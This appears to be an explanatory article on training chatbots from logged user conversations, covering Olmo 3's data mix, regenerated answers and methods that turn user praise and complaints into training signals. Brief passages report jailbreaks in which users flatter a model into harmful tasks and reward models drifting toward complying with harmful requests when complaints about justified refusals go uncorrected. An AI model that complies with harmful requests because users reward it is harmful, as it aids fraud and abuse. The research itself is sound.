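In 2023 the quickest way to build an open chatbot was to train it to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers. Researchers made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on ShareGPT conversations. Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure on about three months of WildChat to make WildLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on four GPUs. They tested both models on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

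WildLlama scored 6.35 and Vicuna 6.13, while Llama-2 Chat, Meta's own chatbot of the same size, scored 6.26. GPT-3.5, which had written most of the answers in WildChat, scored 7.94. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, WildLlama beat Vicuna 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. Both models did worse than Llama-2 Chat in these comparisons, perhaps because Meta had also used RLHF.

Training on raw logs turned a pretrained model into a decent assistant for very little money, but it wasn't as good as the model it imitated. Its small lead over Vicuna suggests that WildChat's messier prompts did no harm. It is weak evidence that they helped, because the two datasets also differed in their answers.

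### What current recipes keep

Olmo 3 is the best place to see how this material is now used, because its developers publish the training data. Its Instruct models answer directly, and its Think models write out their reasoning first. The table shows how many prompts came from each collection at each stage of post-training. The SFT numbers for the Think models are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

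| Stage | WildChat | OpenAssistant | Aya | All prompts | WildChat's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SFT | 302,406 | 7,132 | 99,987 | 2,152,112 | 14% |
| Instruct, DPO | 30,248 | 493 | 6,523 | 259,922 | 12% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 18,761 | – | – | 171,950 | 11% |
| Think, SFT | 83,054 | 6,800 | 98,597 | 2,268,468 | 4% |
| Think, DPO | 40,701 | 1,762 | 4,078 | 200,000 | 20% |
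| Think, reinforcement learning | 7,129 | – | – | 104,869 | 7% |

Most WildChat conversations are not used for training. The 302,406 in the first row would be 29% of the first release, or 9% of the larger non-toxic one. This is partly because the team removed or thinned out excessive greetings and requests its models could not fulfill, such as those for images. For preference tuning of the Instruct models, it also decided early on to limit WildChat to 35% of the prompts. A footnote suggests that the team chose this limit because of what it saw when reading them.

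The rest of the mix is largely mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and tool use, where many answers are easier to check. Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute, also drew on WildChat, and Olmo 3 reused that selection and added to it. Other researchers have since adopted the Olmo 3 mix, so new models in late 2026 are still being trained on requests that people typed in 2023. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages, including the 302,406 WildChat examples, and *WildTrace* (2026) uses Olmo 3's instruction data to study whether outsiders can detect what a model was trained on.

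Users supply only the requests in all these stages. For the DPO pairs, for example, the Olmo 3 team mostly took a good answer from a large model and a bad one from a much smaller model, or had GPT-4.1 judge several models' answers. It did not look for signs of which answer the user had liked.

### Do real requests make a better model?

To decide what to include, the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned an older model, OLMo 2, on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with one extra type of data at a time. Adding WildChat raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 30.9, the best result among eight additions. Data on following precise instructions was close behind at 30.7.

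Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with a reference model's, the score rose from 5.8 to 19.2. The average gain across the other seven benchmarks was about 0.3 points. Scores fell slightly on difficult science questions (25.2 to 23.7) and on following precise instructions (61.7 to 59.7).

A similar experiment for the Think models started from 100,000 reasoning examples. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant together raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 44.2 and the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5, but one coding score dropped from 35.4 to 28.7. Adding instructions generated from invented personas instead raised the average to 45.9, and adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of problems with verified solutions, raised it to 47.3.

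Real requests therefore seem to make a model better at chatting but do little for most of the other skills in these tests. This conclusion is uncertain because each addition brought new answers as well as new prompts. A cleaner experiment would use one model to answer both real and invented requests on the same subjects, then compare models trained on each set, but neither experiment did this. AlpacaEval scores also reflect AI judges' preferences, which may differ from users'.

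### Why a newer model writes the answers

Logged answers contain the errors of the model that wrote them, so supervised fine-tuning on WildChat's original answers trains a model to repeat GPT-3.5's errors. Imitating logged answers can even lower a capable model's scores. Users' requests go out of date much more slowly. For example, someone who wanted a polite letter to a landlord in 2023 would want much the same letter now.

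Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer the requests in 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M, without seeing the original answers. A reward model scored the new answer higher 88% of the time. The reward model may be biased toward the kind of answers the stronger model writes, but that bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) studied how the choice of answering model affects training. They had more than 50 open models answer the requests in WildChat, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. They then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different sets of answers. The benefit of adding more conversations tapered off quickly with the original answers, mostly from GPT-3.5, but with answers from three newer models it kept growing up to 500,000 conversations, the most they tried.

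The results also depended on which newer model wrote the answers. After training on 250,000 conversations, the Llama model scored 41.0 on AlpacaEval if the answers came from Qwen2.5-72B and 13.4 if they came from Command R+, a larger model. On a harder version of MMLU, it scored slightly lower with the Qwen answers (30%) than with the Command R+ answers (32%). The prompts were the same, so these differences came from the answers. Changing the answers affected the chat score more than WildChat did in the Olmo 3 tests.

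Feuer and Hegde trained a model on 246,750 of the conversations, with answers from Qwen, plus about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 20,000 algebra problems. It did better on average across nine benchmarks than a model trained on the Tülu 3 mix, which was about two and a half times as large. The multiple-choice questions, which came from the training material for MMLU, may explain some of the improvement.

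For the same reason, the Olmo 3 team replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1 for the Instruct models, and had DeepSeek R1 answer the chat prompts for the Think models. Jin and colleagues also replaced the original answers, but they did so because they were training a Llama model and did not want it to learn from GPT's output. They kept only the users' messages and had a small Llama model write the replies.

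Rewriting answers with a new model works best for the first message of a conversation, because later messages often respond to the old answer. For example, a user's complaint that ChatGPT dropped the date from a letter makes no sense if the new model's letter includes it. Jin and colleagues gave Llama the surrounding messages when it wrote each answer, which may reduce such mismatches but cannot rule them out.

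New answers can also stop being useful for a model to copy as it improves. When the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned an early Think model further on answers from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing the same answers with worse ones from a tiny model and training with DPO raised the score to 72.9. The team's explanation is that the model had already learned from better examples and had nothing left to gain from copying Qwen3-32B's answers.

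### One model's habits

A model trained on another model's answers picks up its style. In Feuer and Hegde's tests on the same set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times, and a small model trained on its answers used it 808 times. For Llama-3.3-70B and the small model trained on its answers, the counts were 406 and 331. Accuracy carried over less reliably. On six benchmarks, the relative performance of the two large models did not help predict which small model would do better.

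Other habits matter more than formatting. Before training Olmo 3, the team had to filter out answers that mentioned other AI developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, but filters like these miss problems that no one has thought to look for.

Using several models to write the answers does not solve the problem. Feuer and Hegde found that different models' answers to the same request were unusually similar, and that a blend of answers from several models performed no better than expected from the results of its parts. Their benchmarks measured quality, so they could not show whether a blend preserved a wider range of opinions or styles.

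Replacing the answers in WildChat and ShareGPT loses little human variety, because a model wrote them. In OpenAssistant and Aya, people wrote both the prompts and the answers. For the Think models, the Olmo 3 team kept the volunteers' prompts from these two collections and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers. The new answers may well be more accurate and complete, but the Think models learned from them instead of from the answers Aya's contributors wrote to show how a speaker of their language would respond.

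## How well does users' feedback measure quality?

The Olmo 3 team kept users' requests but ignored their reactions to the answers. Those reactions could be valuable because users know what they wanted. They could also mislead, because most users never say whether an answer was good, and those who do may be wrong.

### How much feedback there is

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in the first release of WildChat. Opening requests made up 27.07% of messages, new requests 40.40%, retries of an earlier request with some feedback 26.51%, repeats with nothing added 4.77%, and praise for the answer 1.25%. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. They averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

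GPT-4o used a broad definition of feedback. One user asked what wearing a hood signified in a fictional world, then asked how its social classes saw the habit. GPT-4o labeled the second question as feedback, though the user may just have been curious. Another user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word", although the original request had not included the "+".

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower count from a dataset called WildFeedback, with feedback in only 38,992 of about a million ChatGPT conversations, or roughly 4%. Part of the gap comes from counting conversations instead of messages. Most WildChat conversations have only one exchange, so they contain no written reaction to the answer.

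WildChat is only slightly more varied than some annotated datasets. Jin and colleagues represented the meaning of 500 examples from each dataset as lists of numbers and measured the average distance between those lists. The average was 0.865 for WildChat, 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH-RLHF. More varied requests also do not make the judgments more accurate.

### Finding verdicts in ordinary conversation

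*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) was the first large attempt to collect such reactions from modern chat logs. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared 101 times, in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

| What the user does | Example | Instances |
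|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

People do not always agree on whether a message contains feedback. When a second annotator checked part of the sample, the two annotators' agreement on this question had a kappa of 0.65.

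To process the whole dataset, the researchers had an open model, Mixtral, pick out the passages with feedback and assign each to a category. Of the 134 passages Mixtral flagged in the hand-labeled conversations, 58 (43%) were right, and these made up 58% of the real feedback. It never mistook praise for a complaint or the reverse. When prompted only to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, without the categories, Mixtral flagged 693 passages, and none matched the human labels. With the categories, it extracted 173,859 instances of feedback from the full dataset, about 15 complaints for every instance of praise.

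The researchers then fine-tuned three small pretrained models on about 8,400 examples of praised answers. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the originals' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, almost any chat data would have improved these models, because they had not yet been trained as assistants. A fairer test used the same number of randomly chosen chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the original 75% of the time after training on random chats and 78% after training on praised answers. The advantage of praised answers was 4 percentage points according to one reward model and 6 according to another. Further training on complaints, using KTO, added another 1 to 4 points. Users' verdicts evidently carry some information, but random chats would have produced most of the improvement.

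### What people praise

Liu and colleagues looked more closely at what prompts praise and complaints. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of these messages. This proportion overstates how common feedback is, because 75 of the conversations came from the set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain feedback.

For a larger comparison, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find 1,000 prompts that had led to praise and 1,000 that had led to complaints in each of two datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They also added 1,000 random prompts from each. The praised prompts were slightly more toxic in both datasets. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests.

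The results on prompt quality were less consistent. The researchers scored prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random ones. Many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, in which the user praised the model to coax it into harmful tasks. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 against 0.31), mostly because more of them called for creativity.

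GPT-4o-mini was also bad at recognizing praise. In the conversations that people had fully labeled, only about 26% of the messages it called praise were praise. Such mistakes would usually make differences between groups of prompts look smaller, so the true differences may be larger than those measured. A developer who rewarded every answer that seemed to draw praise would reward many that had drawn none, along with some successful jailbreaks.

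### Does it help to know what was wrong?

A complaint often explains what the user wanted, and that explanation might be more useful than just knowing that the user complained. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. They gave it only the request for one set of answers, and added the old answer and the complaint for the other. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 examples of each kind.

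They tested the models on MT-Bench, whose questions average 92 tokens, and on WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users that average 499 tokens. GPT-4 graded both, on different scales.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
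| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints trains a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. They also tried KTO, which uses the verdict but not the explanation. KTO with feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral gained from KTO in most tests, but much less than from imitating GPT-4o-mini's new answers.

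In a reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful but that AI graders fail to detect the improvement. To show this with answers whose faults were known, they took a strong model's answers to 500 hard requests and had another model plant errors in them. For example, it could remove the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command deletes every account. Two models then revised the flawed answers, with and without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The researchers ran the same comparison on 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM.

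| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test, even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors fixed from 86.3% to 89.7% for Gemini and from 49.2% to 59.5% for Qwen.

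The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better overall. The revision with feedback should have won when it alone had resolved a real complaint. In those cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 54% when Qwen had. Revisions without feedback made more changes to style, which may have swayed the judge.

This weakens the case against feedback, since Liu and colleagues also relied on an AI grader, but it is not conclusive. The 2026 experiments revised individual answers and did not train a model on them. They also used an AI model to judge whether each problem was fixed. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

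Many complaints also apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not a bad answer to the original question. In the 2026 study, an AI model judged that 47.9% of real complaints should affect answers to everyone who asks the same thing. Liu and colleagues did not remove the rest, which could be another reason training on complaints hurt their models.

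### Why a reaction can mislead

Silence is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of the 1,000 people who receive it. If 2% of the satisfied users and 20% of the others react, the developer gets 16 compliments and 40 complaints, so an answer that satisfied 80% of users appears to have satisfied only 29%. The developer could correct for this if it knew the two reaction rates, but they probably differ between kinds of task.

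Developers also cannot assume that users who don't complain are satisfied. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about using AI assistants. When a conversation went badly, many started a new one, switched to another assistant, or took the flawed answer and fixed it themselves. Some of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small model on users' reactions, therefore first uses a model to filter out reactions that are not clear verdicts, including silence, sarcasm and thanks for the assistant's effort. This leaves less data, but it avoids treating abandoned conversations as successes.

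Users' moods also affect their feedback. One interviewee said that before starting a new chat, "I usually yell at it three or four times first." Those messages show that something is wrong, but a program that counts each one separately will record one failure several times. Random changes in mood should average out over many users, but a bias will remain if some tasks, such as fixing code before a deadline, put most people in a bad mood. When a user compares two answers to the same request, their mood affects how they judge both and largely cancels out, which doesn't happen when they give a single answer a thumbs-down.

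Users also miss factual errors because they do not check. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed looked only at an answer's overall structure and called this "more of a gut check". Users won't complain about an invented citation they never look up, and may even thank the assistant for the answer. Another interviewee copied answers without thinking about feedback when short of time, and sometimes held back feedback because they were still learning from the response. Corrections will therefore be rarest on the subjects users know least about, where they most depend on the assistant.

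Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets a refusal may be sincerely dissatisfied, but training on that complaint would make the model more willing to help with fraud. Such complaints were a minor source of error in the chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common among answers that drew complaints and those that didn't. Those logs are mostly from 2023, and a service that refuses more often would presumably get more such complaints.

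It can also be unclear which answer a reaction refers to. Suppose a user presses thumbs-down at the end of a chat in which one answer out of ten was bad. Labeling all ten as bad produces nine false labels, and labeling only the last one as bad is wrong unless it was the bad answer. Liu and colleagues assumed that every comment referred to the latest answer, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Sometimes no single answer is at fault. Ten of the 16 interviewees complained that assistants lost track of the context or the original goal, which can happen gradually over a long conversation.

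### Whose judgment is it?

Even accurate feedback reflects only the opinions of the people who gave it. OpenAssistant's rankings came from volunteers, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of them on the project's Discord server. The survey received 270 answers from a community of over 13,500. Most respondents were men, though their education and familiarity with AI varied widely. The Decoder gives a median age of 26. A few very active people contributed a large share of the data. Most messages were in English or Spanish, and the researchers attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

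Researchers who recruit participants can balance some of these characteristics, but their samples have gaps too. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a DeepMind study, 54% of participants were women, but all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were white. Only 46 of the 1,095 participants in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) were over 60.

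Much less is known about the people behind WildChat. The dataset gives a country for each conversation, based on the IP address. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 37,845 conversations from Australia, about 1% of the later release. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that a free chatbot with no login may have attracted people on low incomes or in countries that ban ChatGPT. Anyone who used a VPN to hide their location would appear under the wrong country. The number of people is also uncertain, because a household can share an IP address and one person can use several. Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each coded address as one user.

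### When users want opposite things

Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. On every question, a sizable majority or plurality shared a preference, while a minority held an opposing one.

| | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Expert: 59.8% | Suitable for beginners: 24.1% | 16.1% |
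| Length | Detailed: 49.9% | Concise: 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious and formal: 84.5% | Casual and humorous: 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured: 77.1% | Free-form: 9.1% | 13.8% |

Among users with a clear preference about length, about 58% wanted detail and 42% wanted brevity. If they choose between a long answer and a short one in those proportions, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the long answer ln(58/42), or about 0.32 points, higher. Suppose the model starts out writing each kind half the time and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1. The RLHF objective is then highest when the odds of a long answer are e^(0.32/0.1), or about 25 to 1. The trained model therefore writes the long answer 96% of the time, even though 42% of these users wanted the short one.

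The calculation also ignores how strongly people feel. Each choice counts the same, though the 58 may barely care about length while the 42 find long answers useless. The result also depends on the number of ratings, not the number of people. If those who prefer short answers rate twice as often, the count becomes 84 to 58 in their favor, and the model is trained to write short answers that most users do not want. A few very active contributors could have this effect in a dataset like OpenAssistant's.

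Minority opinions can also disappear before training starts. When OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked the same answers differently, Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule based on which answer in each pair the majority prefers. The merged ranking does not show whether a majority was narrow.

### How far personalization helps

Jin and colleagues summarized each user's preferences from past conversations and used the summaries in training, instead of averaging preferences across users. OpenAI's o3 model then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations from 100 users. A model trained with a generic reward won 52.7% of comparisons on how well the answer suited the user, and one trained with rewards based on the summaries won 61.0%. The second model also followed instructions better than the first, winning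 46.8% of comparisons rather than 43.3%.

Paying too much attention to a user's general preferences can make a model worse at following the current request. When the second model also received a summary of the user's preferences while answering, its score for suiting the user rose slightly, to 62.3%, but its score for following instructions fell to 44.7%. Some people want step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but a quick answer about everyday matters, so a summary of their general preferences can be wrong for a particular question.

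The test may also overstate how well the method works, because o3 inferred each user's preferences with the same prompt the researchers had used to write the training summaries. Ten people who judged a sample of the answers also preferred the personalized model to the Llama model it was built on, but they were standing in for the original users.

Personalization works best for differences in taste among regular users. The researchers trained only on people with at least three conversations and tested on people with at least ten, so a first-time visitor would still get an answer designed for the average user. Personalization also cannot make up for what users fail to notice. A user's past reactions may show that they like short answers with statistics, but not whether the statistics were right if the user never checked them.

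## How does a conversation become a training signal?

When a user types "You dropped the date," anyone reading the chat can see what went wrong. But supervised fine-tuning needs an answer to imitate, DPO needs two answers to the same request, and a reward model needs rankings or scores. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to turn complaints into these kinds of data, and one way to train on complaints directly.

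### Pairing a bad answer with a better one

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned users' complaints into preference pairs for DPO. They started with 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, adapted from rules that GPT-4 had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. For example, satisfied users thank the assistant or share personal details, while dissatisfied ones ask for revisions or point out factual errors. GPT-4o then looked for these signs in WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well for satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and less well for dissatisfaction (0.50).

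The researchers built each pair in four steps:

1. GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted. For the landlord letter, this might be "keep every date."
2. The conversation up to the bad answer became the prompt.
3. The bad answer became the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o wrote a new answer with the summary in its instructions, along with the sentence "The response should be safe." This became the preferred answer.

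The result was 20,281 pairs. For a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers itself, but was given the summary only when writing the preferred one.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. For comparison, they did the same with requests from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, but GPT-4o chose the better answers without using user reactions. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

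| | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o's answers, WildFeedback | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o's answers, UltraFeedback | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| The model's own answers, WildFeedback | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| The model's own answers, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |

WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But UltraFeedback, which doesn't use users' reactions, also raised every score, so most of the improvement didn't depend on those reactions. The two datasets also contain different requests, so users' complaints may not explain all of WildFeedback's advantage.

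No user saw the new answers. GPT-4o checked 500 pairs against summaries of what the users wanted. It chose the answer labeled "preferred" in just over 70% of the pairs it had generated itself, but in only about half of the small models' pairs. The researchers discarded the small models' pairs that failed this check but kept all of GPT-4o's, some of which probably trained models to favor the worse answer.

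Some users also want things a developer does not. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "unfiltered" answers, and acknowledge that their one-sentence safety instruction is not foolproof.

### Rewriting one answer or ranking 64

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, user-guided rewrites, Llama-3.1-8B revises its own answer after a complaint, based on what the user said. The revision and the original form a pair for DPO. WildFeedback instead used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to supply the better answer. In RLHI, a separate reward model scores both answers, and the researchers drop any revision that scores below the original. Without quality filtering, most of the benefit disappeared.

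Most requests are never followed by a complaint. For these, the other version, user-based rewards, has Llama write 64 answers to each request. A reward model scores the answers using a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. Llama writes new answers throughout training, a method called online DPO, so that it keeps learning from its current mistakes.

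The researchers also ran each version without its information about the user.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user summary | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user summary | 77.9% |

The 77.9% was higher than any RLHF method's score on the test's leaderboard, but nearly all of the gain came from training on users' requests with an ordinary reward model. Giving the reward model a summary of the user added less than a point. Without the adjustment for length, the summaries added about ten points (83.4% against 73.3%), which suggests that they mostly led the model to write longer answers.

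AlpacaEval has no particular user behind each question, so it cannot measure whether an answer suits the person who asked. Complaints made more difference on the held-back WildChat conversations, where o3 judged the answers. The model trained on rewrites with complaints beat ChatGPT's original answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the model trained on rewrites without them.

This is a better result for complaints than Liu and colleagues got by having models imitate answers that took complaints into account. The filtering may explain part of the difference, and so may DPO, which shows the model what to avoid as well as what to copy. Jin and colleagues got worse results when they trained the model to imitate only the better answer in each pair.

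RLHI also raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but with simulated conversations, because the researchers knew of no public collection of real chats about difficult reasoning problems. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and had a simulated user make comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Llama revised the solutions using these comments, which never gave the correct answer. Training on the revisions also raised accuracy outside mathematics, from 26.3% to 33.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

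However, the simulated user always knew which step was wrong, while a student who asks an assistant for help with a problem usually does not. The result shows that a model can learn from being told where its mistake is, but it does not show that the public can identify those mistakes.

### Grading answers by the user's next message

RLHI borrowed its reward model, which other researchers had trained on pairs of answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained one on users' reactions alone. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, read the follow-up messages in WildChat and grade the answers that came before them:

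| Grade | What the user's next message shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit rejection |
| 2 | Correction of an error |
| 3 | Positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question |
| 4 | Explicit satisfaction |

If the user replied "You dropped the date," the letter would get a 2. The grader had to label a message neutral when the evidence was weak, and the researchers later discarded neutral examples. Because this left few positive examples, they also counted a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it. This added 12,310 examples. They checked the rule on only 20 cases and found that it held in 90% of them. They ended up with about 186,000 graded answers in English and Chinese.

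The reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer: that its grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

For example, if the three probabilities for a letter were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its score would be 2.6, which is the model's expected value for the user's grade. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, this one can learn from single answers, and a developer can compare its scores across requests, such as to block every answer that scores below 2.

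Peng and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter reward model with eight others trained on preference pairs, some almost nine times as large. Theirs scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more attractively written wrong one (69.7%, against 62.8% for the runner-up). It was only average at predicting which of two answers people would choose (62.5%, against 64.6% for the best model), and it beat only one of the other models on RewardBench, an older test.

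Surprisingly, reactions from ordinary users produce a better judge of correctness than of popularity. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because people complain when a long answer turns out to be wrong. Some of the advantage may instead come from their starting model, Qwen3, which is newer than the models most rivals were built on.

The reward model was also useful in training. The researchers took 20,000 requests from another dataset and had Llama-3.1-8B write eight answers to each as training went on. Online DPO with their reward model raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 33.1% to 41.3%, while ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 37.9%. The average across six tests, including two of mathematics, rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with their model. When the answers were written before training began, the average reached only 58.6. Jin and colleagues reported a starting AlpacaEval score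 of 20.9% for the same Llama model, so it is safer to compare gains within a study than scores between studies.

Both studies found that collecting data from more users helps. With the amount of data held constant, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and Peng and colleagues got better reward models when they increased the number of users tenfold.

Grading responses by users' reactions is least reliable when users complain about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. Leaving out even these few corrections made their smaller reward model favor compliance far more often. It preferred a justified refusal to a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%, and a helpful answer to a needless refusal 97.0% of the time, up from 72.0%.

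### Comparing each word before and after the reply

A grade applies to a whole answer, even if only one part of it was bad. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, called self-distillation, that assigns credit or blame to each word. A model can often improve its answer after reading the user's next message, so the method trains it to answer that way from the start.

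Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The model does not write a new answer. It goes through the old one again and works out how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known what the user would say next. To do this, the researchers add o to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. The signal for the token in position i is

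A_i = log [ p(y_i | x, o) / p(y_i | x) ],

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. A positive value means that the user's message makes the token look like a better choice, and a negative value means that it makes the token look worse. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to A_i.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

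| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after the complaint | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma because the answer should have stopped before it. Once the model has written a comma, "water is wet" is a natural continuation, even for a model that has the complaint in its context. Training on this example makes the comma less likely after "YES" and leaves the probability of "YES" almost unchanged. If the user had pressed thumbs-down and the developer had used KTO, training would have made the whole answer less likely, including the correct "YES".

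For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, containing about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. They used only the logged conversations, not WildFeedback's summaries or rewritten answers. The calculation was only an approximation because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, whereas in principle the model should learn from its own. As a check, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers.

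| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 18.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| Hard prompts in mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.2 |

Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged responses halved its AlpacaEval score, partly because the model was already better than GPT-3.5 on many of these tests. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The same logs improved the model when the training took account of what users said next.

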